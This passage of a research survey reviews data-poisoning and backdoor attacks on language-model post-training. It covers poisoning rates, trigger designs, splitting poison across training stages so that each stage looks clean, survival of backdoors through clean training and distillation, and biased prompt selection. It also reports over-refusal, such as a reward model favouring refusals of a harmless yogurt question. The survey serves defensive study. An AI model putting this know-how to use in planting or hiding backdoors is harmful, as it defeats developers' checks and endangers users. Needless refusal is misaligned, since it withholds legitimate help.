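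The assistant was harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters, gave the assistants 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were planted, and it was stronger at 10%.

Running PPO over the prompts twice lowered the threshold to 3%, although the backdoor was then weaker than at 5%. Planting only prompts about murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but that backdoor, which worked well on requests about murder, generalized poorly to other harmful subjects.

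Rando and Tramèr call the rates needed to poison the assistant likely impractical. That may be true for one worker among thousands, but at one point about 20 people had supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data. They averaged 4% each, so a single prolific worker could have come close to the required rate. A dishonest vendor that supplied the whole dataset would easily exceed it.

### Why PPO weakens the attack

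In a planted comparison, the attacker marks an existing harmful answer as preferred. During PPO, the attacker supplies only the prompt and the assistant writes the answers, so a high score for harmful answers has an effect only if the assistant sometimes produces one. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one PPO prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so the assistant has few chances to produce a harmful answer that the reward model will score highly. At 5%, one prompt in 20 contains it. A higher rate also makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings.

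Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason. Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so a training method has to tolerate many wrong choices to work at all, and that tolerance may also protect it against planted ones.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned data using SFT alone. At poisoning rates of both 5% and 10%, the trigger failed to produce harmful answers to new prompts, and they concluded that PPO made the backdoor generalize. Later work shows that SFT alone can also do this in some settings. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, about 50 planted demonstrations led Llama models to answer most new harmful questions when the trigger was present. The SFT data in the 2023 experiment may have been poorly suited to an attack, because each planted demonstration was the rejected answer from an old comparison, and the two answers in a comparison often differ only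 slightly.

For simplicity, the main experiment also included the planted records in the SFT stage that came before the reward model. Rando and Tramèr report that the attack works without them. (Poisoning both stages deliberately is a separate problem.)

### Giving the two jobs to different people

Every planted comparison in this attack has a wrong label, so checking the labels could catch it. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks for dishonest choices. They mention in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompt and another could rank the answers. The footnote adds that Anthropic's researchers had not explored this because using a single annotator per prompt gave good results.

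If a second, honest person ranked the answers, the secret word would still be in the prompt, but the safer answer would be marked as better. This would remove the planted choice and also teach the reward model that the word changes nothing. The word would have little effect by itself, because reward-model training depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and anything a prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out. The trigger matters only if it changes which answer the ranker marks as better.

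Re-ranking a random sample is a much weaker safeguard. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If that rate applied here, a reviewer who re-ranked 1,000 honest comparisons would disagree with about 370 of them. Reversing 5% of the choices would raise the expected number to 383, but the actual count commonly varies by about 15 through chance. Grouping the comparisons by worker makes the attack far easier to see. Among 100 comparisons from a worker who reversed every choice, the reviewer would agree with about 37 instead of 63.

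The next table shows how changes to the procedure would affect the attack. Rando and Tramèr tested none of these changes, so the entries are inferences from how the attack works.

| Change | What fails | What the annotator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An independent person ranks the answers | The link between the trigger and the harmful answer | Put the trigger in the data |
| PPO uses prompts from another source | The assistant's practice on the trigger | Poison the reward model |
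| The developer re-ranks a sample from each worker | The assumption that nobody checks the choices | Hide a few reversed choices among many honest ones |
| DPO replaces the reward model and PPO | Nothing | Train the assistant directly on the planted pairs |

The first safeguard works only if the attacker doesn't control the ranker. It would stop a lone worker, but two employees of a dishonest vendor could cooperate.

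OpenAI's 2022 procedure for InstructGPT happened to take all of its PPO prompts from customers, so a labeler's secret word would have reached the assistant in that stage only if a customer had used it too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still assumes shared prompts, using the same poisoned dataset for the reward model and for PPO.

A search for harmful prompts would not help much, because data for harmlessness training is supposed to contain them.

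### DPO compared with PPO

DPO has no separate stage in which the assistant practises on prompts, so a developer can't protect it by changing the PPO prompts. For each pair, training makes this quantity small:

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. In a planted pair, y₁ is the harmful answer, and DPO directly raises its probability relative to that of the safe one.

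This did not make DPO much easier to poison in tests by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) when the planted records were picked at random. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, they repeated the attack on the same Anthropic data, using DPO on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. DPO needed 4% to 5% of the records to be planted, about the same as PPO.

The paper's headline figure of 0.5% comes from an attacker who chose the records using a copy of the target model already trained on clean data. Similar attempts to choose better records had not helped against PPO. Few vendors would have such a copy of an unreleased model, and using a different model might not work. The records that mattered most for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models, Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top records with each other.

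Even with that access, whether 0.5% had a similar effect to 4% or 5% depends on the measure. On Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the triggered answers 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness with 0.5% chosen records and 3.43 with 4% random ones. A clean reward model scored the damage lower with the chosen records than with the random ones, at 2.5 against 3.0 on Llama 2, 1.6 against 3.0 on Mistral, and 2.5 against 5.3 on Gemma.

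The same researchers also tested an attack on Mistral without control over the prompts, in which they only reversed choices. To make the model harmful, they had to reverse about 25% of the comparisons when they selected them carefully and about 50% when they selected them at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that developers should protect the integrity of the prompts. However, the two attacks have different goals. Without a trigger, the reversed choices have to outweigh the honest ones on every harmful request, whereas a backdoor only has to work where the trigger appears.

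A model can also learn a planted preference under DPO without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs were planted. Training raised the share of cases in which a Qwen model gave the planted favourite the higher probability from 1.3% to 99.6%, and for a Pythia model from 6.5% to 98.7%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts, they showed the planted behaviour far less consistently. This may be because the DPO formula rewards the gap between the two answers, so training can succeed by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one likely enough for the model to write it. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't eliminate the gap between judging and writing that Rando and Tramèr found with PPO.

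### How much models differ

Those experiments covered only a few models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. The trigger was a short, ordinary sentence at the end of the prompt.

In the first of their two attacks, they edited the preferred answer in 3% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and left the ranking unchanged. An independent ranker might well still prefer the edited answer, although some of the insertions were plainly out of place, such as a suggestion to visit Starbucks made to a user who had talked about killing people. This attack requires control over the text of the answers, which an annotator doesn't have when the model writes them.

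With the trigger, the average rise in how often a model mentioned the planted subject ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without it, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. Model size did not reliably predict vulnerability. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rise was 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the largest. The larger of two Yi models was more resistant than the smaller one.

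Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of planted data can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their own formulas point the other way. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, they fit

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. Each additional percentage point of planted data multiplies f by about four. That gives 0.06% of answers with no planted data, 0.25% at a rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. On this curve a small amount of poison does very little, and the danger comes from adding more.

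The second attack reversed rankings in 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to make a model's answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness fell most, dropping 58 points from a clean score of 64 in Llama 3.1 8B. Honesty fell by no more than 12 points in any model. The reversed pairs were close in overall quality, so a ranker asked only which answer was better might not object to the reversal, though one who scored helpfulness and honesty separately would be more likely to.

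Changing the training formula offered limited protection. On Llama 2 7B, a similar attack caused an average drop of 30.0 points with DPO, and 22.7 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. The drop was 28.6 points with rDPO, a variant designed for reversed labels. rDPO treats wrong labels as random noise, but in this attack the reversed labels always accompany the same sentence.

In another test, every training prompt stated the current year. Prompts dated 2022 or 2023 had honest rankings, and those dated 2024 or 2025 had reversed ones. Llama 3 8B then gave unhelpful answers to prompts dated 2026 and 2027 as well, though neither year had appeared in training. The model had apparently learned a rule about dates, so removing 2024 and 2025 from users' prompts would not have disabled the backdoor.

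Poisoning the demonstrations was more effective than poisoning the preferences. Planting the mentions in the SFT data raised the rate at which Phi-2 mentioned the chosen subject by 86 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the preference attack.

### Rewording and mood as triggers

A word like "SUDO" is conspicuous in a list of prompts. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *AdvBDGen* by using a reworded version of each prompt as the trigger, so the planted records shared no fixed phrase. As in the 2023 attack, they changed the prompts and the rankings but not the answers.

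The researchers poisoned between 1% and 5% of about 75,000 comparisons from a dataset called BeaverTails and used DPO to train several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When at least about 3% of the comparisons (some 2,250) were poisoned, the reworded prompts triggered the backdoor roughly as well as a fixed sentence. Rephrasing prompts in a generally informal style did not reliably produce a backdoor, so the models were not simply responding to any change of wording.

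Retraining a poisoned model on known triggers with honest rankings removed the backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence far more easily than the one triggered by reworded prompts, even when the researchers assumed that the developer had found 1,000 of the reworded prompts. The published version of *AdvBDGen* reports that another defence greatly weakened both kinds of backdoor. This defence disturbs the model's internal representations during training and does not depend on the trigger's wording.

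In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a trigger that combined a violent request with an angry tone, and the planted records again had reversed rankings. An angry person asking for help with violence could set off this backdoor by accident, without knowing a secret word, and would be among the people an assistant should be most careful with.

The researchers poisoned 1% or 10% of the harmlessness comparisons and tested the models on angry messages that had not appeared in training. At 1%, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with such a message. A model poisoned with "SUDO" instead, and trained on none of the angry messages, gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same requests, so the angry trigger accounts for about 24 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it accounts for 34.

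Angry messages also worked later in a conversation. The researchers first made a violent request in neutral terms and, if the model refused, sent up to three angry messages. The model complied 75% of the time.

Dutta and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO, and their results support only a modest difference. On Gemma 2B, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate with unseen angry messages was 61.7% under DPO and 57.3% under PPO. At 10%, the rates were 76.0% and 69.2%. With "SUDO" as the trigger, PPO was slightly more resistant than DPO at 1% but slightly less resistant at 10%.

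Under PPO, the trigger "SUDO" succeeded 62.5% of the time with 1% of the comparisons planted, whereas Rando and Tramèr needed 5%. The planted and test prompts were all about violence, and concentrating on one subject had also lowered the threshold in 2023. The models and the way of judging harm differed too, so 5% is better read as the result of one set-up than as a general safety margin for PPO.

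### Training without human rankings

Some newer training methods don't need anyone to rank answers. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a fixed rule scores each one, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. Training then favours the answers that score above the rest of the group. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls this essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preferences.

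Rule-based scoring protects only against false rankings. Someone still supplies the prompts, and in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) a small amount of planted training data was enough to create a backdoor under this kind of scoring, with no annotator ranking answers. The trigger made the model bypass its safety training.

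## One supplier for both demonstrations and preference prompts

A firm that writes demonstrations for a developer may also write the prompts for its preference data. The labelers for InstructGPT did both. Most poisoning experiments target only one of these datasets. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted records in both and found that two attacks can succeed together when each fails alone.

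### The models and the planted records

Sanderson and colleagues trained four models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, first on demonstrations and then on preferences. For the preference stage, they used either DPO or PPO with a reward model. They also ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence on some of the models.

The SFT data had 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,500 harmful requests answered with refusals. In each planted example, a fixed everyday sentence followed the harmful request, and a harmful answer replaced the refusal. The paper gives its SFT poisoning rate as a share of the 4,500 refusals, so a rate of 0.5% means 22 or 23 planted demonstrations and 2% means 90. These are about 0.09% and 0.37% of all 24,500 SFT examples.

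The preference data came from the same Anthropic harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned. The planted records had the trigger sentence in the prompt and the two answers swapped. Here the poisoning rate is a share of all the comparisons, so 1% of the full set of about 42,500 would be roughly 425 records.

The researchers measured the attack success rate by counting how many of 250 harmful test requests each model complied with. They also had a clean reward model score the answers, because the count doesn't distinguish a vague offer of help from detailed instructions.

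### Two weak attacks that work together

After SFT, 90 planted demonstrations were enough to push the attack success rate above 90%, while compliance without the trigger stayed near zero. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models, so even a developer who tested the finished assistant with the trigger would have found little wrong.

Planting comparisons for PPO alone also had little effect, even at 5% of the preference data, or about 2,100 records. But when the same trigger was in 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons, the backdoor survived PPO in the three larger models. In Llama, the clean reward model scored triggered answers lower than ordinary ones only when both datasets contained planted records. With 5% of the comparisons planted, 22 or 23 planted demonstrations made a clear difference.

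Rando and Tramèr planted SFT records in their main experiment, which may partly explain why 5% was enough there, although they report that the attack worked without those records.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why PPO might need both. Suppose the assistant answers a triggered request harmfully with probability q and safely otherwise, and the reward model gives these answers the scores r_h and r_s. If q = σ(z), where z is the quantity that training adjusts, the expected score changes with z at the rate

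q(1 − q)(r_h − r_s)

Planted demonstrations raise q, the probability of a harmful answer, and planted comparisons make harmful answers score higher than safe ones (r_h − r_s > 0). If the supplier plants only demonstrations, harmful answers are common but score badly, so PPO trains them away. Planting only comparisons would make harmful answers score well, but the assistant hardly ever writes one for PPO to reinforce. For the same difference in scores, PPO pushes towards harmful answers about 90 times more strongly at q = 0.9 than at q = 0.001.

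The calculation leaves out PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which would also help preserve a backdoor already in the SFT model. Nor does the calculation explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the comparisons were planted. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a capacity threshold, but one resistant model is weak evidence for that.

### Dividing the planted records between SFT and DPO

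DPO trains on the harmful answer in a planted pair even if the model would not have written it, so it depends less on the demonstrations. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B. The comparison counts are based on the assumption that the researchers used the full Anthropic set.

| Planted demonstrations | Planted comparisons | Total records | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 (4% of refusals) | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
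| None | About 640 (1.5%) | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | About 850 (2%) | About 850 | 100% |
| About 22 (0.5% of refusals) | About 425 (1%) | About 450 | 100% |
| 90 (2% of refusals) | About 210 (0.5%) | About 300 | 60.8% |

The paper finds that splitting the poisoned data between stages, with 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons, is more effective than poisoning 1.5% at one stage. Adding these percentages is misleading, because 1% of the refusals is 45 records and 1% of the comparisons is about 425. The split's advantage is larger when measured in records, since it reached 100% success with about 190 fewer records than the DPO-only attack at 1.5%. The model also learned the backdoor in fewer training steps. The final success rate rose only modestly, by 18 of the 250 test requests.

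Sanderson and colleagues call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attack looks negligible when tested alone. This description is much more accurate for PPO than for DPO, where planted comparisons alone succeeded on 92.8% of requests.

### Separate attackers and a shared supplier

The researchers also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers, one planted in 1% of Llama's refusals (45 demonstrations) and the other in 1% of the DPO comparisons. On average, the clean reward model scored answers without a trigger at 1.14, those with the SFT trigger at 0.44 and those with the DPO trigger at −5.23. Using both triggers at once had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone.

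With PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. This suggests that the two datasets reinforce each other's effect mainly when they share a trigger. But only 3% of the comparisons were planted in this test, compared with 5% in the successful attack, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

No vendor took part in the experiments, so their implications for data vendors are an inference. A firm that supplied both datasets could put the same phrase in each, which two firms acting independently would be unlikely to do. A developer that judged each dataset by the results for that dataset alone might accept the demonstrations because clean preference training suppresses what they plant, and the comparisons because PPO resists them. The two datasets could still produce a backdoor when used together.

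If the PPO prompts came from customers, as they did for InstructGPT, PPO would probably work much like clean training and suppress the backdoor.

Every planted record in these experiments had a wrong label, so a label check could catch it. If 22 of the 24,500 demonstrations are planted, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of including at least one. A sample of 1,000 drawn only from the harmful requests would almost certainly include several. Sanderson and colleagues did not test whether correctly labelled records can reinforce each other across stages.

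### Whether the backdoor is dormant or gone

According to the paper, preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without erasing it, and planted preference data reactivate it. The two-stage experiments don't quite establish this, because in the successful runs the planted comparisons were present throughout preference training and may have kept the backdoor active all along.

Running all three stages gives a more direct test. When clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, it largely suppressed the SFT backdoor before PPO began, and poisoning 5% of the comparisons used for PPO did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO much better. Results for Llama and Qwen3 8B were similar. If the SFT backdoor was only dormant after clean DPO, this attack wasn't strong enough to reactivate it.

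In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B agent to transfer money whenever an internet address from a certain range appeared. They then installed a second backdoor and trained the agent to ignore its trigger, which also stopped the original behaviour. But when they translated the activity in the model's intermediate layers into words, some of the words were still linked to the original trigger.

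This was a single illustrated case. Before the repair, words linked to the trigger were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, so their presence afterwards doesn't prove that the agent still recognised the trigger or show that the behaviour could return.

### Later training that leaves a backdoor in place

Clean training has had very different effects on other backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to answer in German after a trigger. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers then reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on Alpaca.

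The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining barely changed. In their largest agent, its success rate over 32 attempts stayed between 91% and 93% from SFT through DPO and reinforcement learning. Like Sanderson and colleagues, they used Anthropic's safety comparisons for DPO. Those comparisons train a model in how to respond to harmful requests, the behaviour that the planted demonstrations had changed, but not in which command to run on a computer. Clean training may therefore work best when it covers the same behaviour as the backdoor.

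In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agents on ordinary coding tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning.

| Coding agent | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After reinforcement learning |
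|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning on the same kind of task barely changed what remained. In a separate test with the trigger placed early in the agent's work, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the rise could be partly chance.

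Both groups used GRPO. Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it needs no outside rankings. Their argument assumes that one trusted operator runs the training, and their appendix cites earlier work in which attackers poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generated some of the answers.

The argument also does not cover backdoors planted in earlier training stages. A developer that replaced DPO or PPO with GRPO might lose a stage that would have suppressed the effect of planted demonstrations. No experiment here compares the two choices on the same poisoned model.

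### Passing a backdoor to a smaller model

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, training a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student can train on the teacher's written answers or on its logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next word. If the teacher has a backdoor, the student might acquire it.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, began by testing six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a student on Alpaca, where the triggers were rare or absent. Every student gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of triggered requests. One teacher, a poisoned model released by Rando and Tramèr, had an attack success rate of 93.3%, compared with 2.0% for its student.

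The researchers then designed a trigger to survive distillation, using several words that were each common in the distillation data but rarely appeared together. It achieved an attack success rate of up to about 60% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama student when the attacker had trained the teacher and anticipated what sort of data the developer would use for distillation, and the student copied the teacher's logits.

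Some other students often gave harmful answers even without the trigger. A Qwen student did so for 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so distillation had weakened its refusals generally. A Mistral student with a Llama teacher had rates of 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, which is no sign of a backdoor. The evidence was clearer when the planted behaviour was answering in French, which the Mistral student did 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it.

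Students appear to pick up this type of trigger only if they copy the teacher's logits. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used a similar trigger to make teachers refuse ordinary requests. Students that trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students that matched the teachers' logits on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%. A vendor that delivers only finished text would therefore have little chance of passing on a backdoor this way.

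A student model can learn to respond to its teacher's backdoor trigger when the distillation prompts contain that trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give a fixed refusal when a rare string appeared at the end of a prompt. Students did not learn to respond to the string when no distillation prompt contained it. When 150 of the 3,000 prompts did, a Qwen student with half a billion parameters refused 95% of triggered requests if trained to match the teacher's logits, and 62% if trained only on the teacher's text. The student trained on logits had not learned the exact trigger, since it also refused 44% of requests ending in other short strings.

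A supplier of distillation prompts could therefore help an existing backdoor reach a new model without writing any of the answers. If it also wrote the answers, it might not need a poisoned teacher. Llama and Gemma students with about a billion parameters learned the backdoor from 150 planted prompts and answers alone, and then refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests. The smaller Qwen student, trained the same way, refused only about 10%.

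## Leaving subjects out or filling the data with them

A vendor could also distort a model through its choice of what to ask about, without using a trigger or a wrong answer. The simplest method, which this section calls omission, is to leave a subject out of the safety or preference data, for example by supplying refusals of harmful requests in English but none in Swahili. In over-representation, the vendor supplies far more data on a subject than the assistant needs. In one-sided selection, it supplies the right amount but picks only questions whose honest answers lean one way. All three methods change the prompt distribution, p(x), but leave every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

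### Earlier attacks on a chosen group

Attacks that harm a model on one group of ordinary inputs are older than chat assistants. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) sorted the training data of several classifiers into groups of similar examples, picked one group, and added examples that resembled it but had the wrong label. They then tested the classifier on new members of the group, which needed no trigger to be misclassified.

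In one test, researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on 12,500 film reviews. It was 91.3% accurate when the data were clean. They divided the reviews into 100 groups, averaging 125 reviews each. When they planted two reviews for every genuine one in a group, the group's error rate rose by an average of 30 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups and by 51 points in the worst. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most one point, so a test of overall accuracy would have shown little change. These were the most vulnerable groups, however, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely between groups.

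All of those planted labels were wrong, so a label check could catch them. Later versions have the same weakness. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines its attack by flipped labels, and Dutta and colleagues reversed the rankings when they targeted angry people making violent requests. The closest result for correct labels is the proof by Blum and colleagues, but it covers a simple learning rule, not language models.

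### Languages missing from refusal training

Language coverage is a convenient way to study omission because it is easy to check which languages a dataset includes. Accidental gaps are common. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

Some models refuse harmful requests much less reliably in languages other than English. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests in English, 19.2% in Korean and 48.6% in Swahili. Gemma 2 9B stayed below 7% in all the languages listed. These figures don't isolate the effect of leaving refusals out of the training data, since models are also trained on much less ordinary text in Swahili.

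Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled the refusal data directly. They took two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to stop refusing, and used DPO to train them to refuse again with different mixtures of 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers in the six languages with the least training text: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

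| Languages in the refusal training | Training pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on English alone produced most of the reduction in harmful answers, though the models had already been trained to refuse once and may have been relearning. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian when the other languages were left out. Part of the difference from the full set may be due to size, since the English set was a twelfth as large. The paper says that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates of harmful answers for both models, but its own averages show that this was the worst of the four mixtures for the smaller 8B model.

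The smaller model did well with English alone, but it became much less likely to answer in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A test that counted only harmful answers would not detect this drop.

It also matters which language is missing. When the researchers trained the 8B model on refusals in Latvian alone, it still gave harmful answers to 35.0% of English requests. When they trained it on English alone, it gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, lower than the 8.1% after training on Latvian alone. A vendor that left Latvian out of a set with plenty of English might therefore do very little to weaken the model's refusals in Latvian.

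The strongest evidence that refusals carry over to untrained languages comes from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026), which trained models on safety data in 44 languages and tested them in 60. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages other than English and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 untrained ones. For two other models, Apertus and Olmo, the share in the untrained languages also ended within about 1.2 percentage points of the share in the trained ones.

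Some languages were exceptions to these averages. Apertus's rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, which the training left out, and Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which the training included. Training doesn't guarantee protection even in the languages it includes, so developers have to test each language they care about.

### Why refusals carry over, and where they don't

Refusals carry over partly because a model seems to use some of the same internal connections to refuse in different languages. Miao and colleagues identified connections that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used when refusing in both English and another language. Disabling them raised the model's rate of harmful answers in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen connections changed almost nothing.

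*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in one language and removing it while the model answered in others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), removing the English pattern made models comply with nearly every harmful request in Belarusian, so refusals in Belarusian did depend on it. But the models were already poorly protected in Bashkir and Tajik, and the patterns found in those two languages had no measurable effect on refusals in any language. A shared refusal mechanism helps with a language missing from the data only if requests in that language activate it.

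Refusals may also carry over between kinds of harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) concludes that models produce different types of harmful content through a shared mechanism. The researchers used examples of one category of harm to choose which parts of a model to remove, excluded every example of a second category, then measured the effect on the second. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a filter that selects the words in a dataset that a model learns from. The researchers built it without any examples of privacy violations, and it still protected a model much better than ordinary SFT when they added such examples to the training data.

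It can be hard to guess which omissions will do damage. *HyperSafe* (2026) tested an add-on that restores refusals to fine-tuned models, removing one type of training data at a time. The rate of harmful answers stayed at 0.05% without dialogue and was 0.08% without mathematics and code, but it rose to 4.88% without instruction-following data. That last removal took out six of the 18 datasets, compared with two or three in the other tests, so having less data may partly explain the increase. Still, a developer looking for safety gaps would probably check the harmful requests before the ordinary instructions.

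### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A gap in preference data can leave a reward model no more accurate than chance. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then measured how often they scored the better of two answers higher, where chance is 50%. They compared ordinary reward models, which produce a separate score, with the implicit kind that DPO creates, whose score comes from the probability the language model gives an answer.

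| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The models trained only on mathematics were almost useless on other subjects. Few developers would buy such a narrow dataset, so the models trained on general chat better represent what happens when a vendor leaves out one subject. Of those, the ordinary reward models lost 13 points on mathematics and code, while the implicit ones gained seven. Test sets can differ in difficulty, which makes changes in score hard to interpret, but harder mathematics and code tests alone would have lowered both kinds' scores.

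A gap in a small subject would barely change an overall accuracy score. If a subject makes up 2% of the test prompts and accuracy on it falls from 75% to 50%, total accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that a reward model can do well on new comparisons overall but fail consistently on one group of prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on a public benchmark may mislead if the assistant trains on different prompts, because it will use the reward model's scores on those prompts.

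### Too much of one subject

Over-representation can do harm even when the extra examples are good. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base version of Apertus either on a mixture of about a quarter safety data and the rest general instructions, or on the safety data alone. The safety data included helpful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones.

The model trained on the mixture refused 4.6% of a set of harmless cybersecurity requests, while the one trained only on safety data refused 38.7%. In a newer version of Apertus, the rates were 5.2% and 66.6%. On some other tests of needless refusal, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result. DPO afterwards lowered the cybersecurity refusal rates of the models trained only on safety data to 2.4% and 4.1%. Training only on safety data is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show what effect a smaller excess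 would have.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found a related fault in a reward model for harmlessness used with Anthropic's preference data. Assistants trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave those refusals high scores. A second reward model, not used in the training, gave them low scores. The paper does not attribute the fault to the mix of prompts, but a reward model trained mostly on comparisons in which the refusal was preferred could plausibly learn to favour refusals on all kinds of prompts.

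Extra examples don't always have an effect, though. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, adding honestly answered questions about a subject barely changed the model's opinions of it.

### Honest answers that lean one way

Suppose a developer orders 1,000 questions about cast-iron pans for a cooking assistant. An honest answer scores +1 if it counts in favour of the pans, −1 if it counts against them and 0 if it does neither. If d(q) is the share of questions of type q, and s(q) is the score of the honest answer, the average lean of the data is

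S = Σ d(q) s(q)

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Question | Honest answer | Score | Share in real use | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold heat well? | Yes | +1 | 25% | 5% |
| Will it last? | Yes, for decades | +1 | 20% | 5% |
| What size suits two people? | About 25 centimetres | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Is it heavy? | Yes | −1 | 25% | 40% |
| Will it rust if I leave it wet? | Yes | −1 | 20% | 40% |

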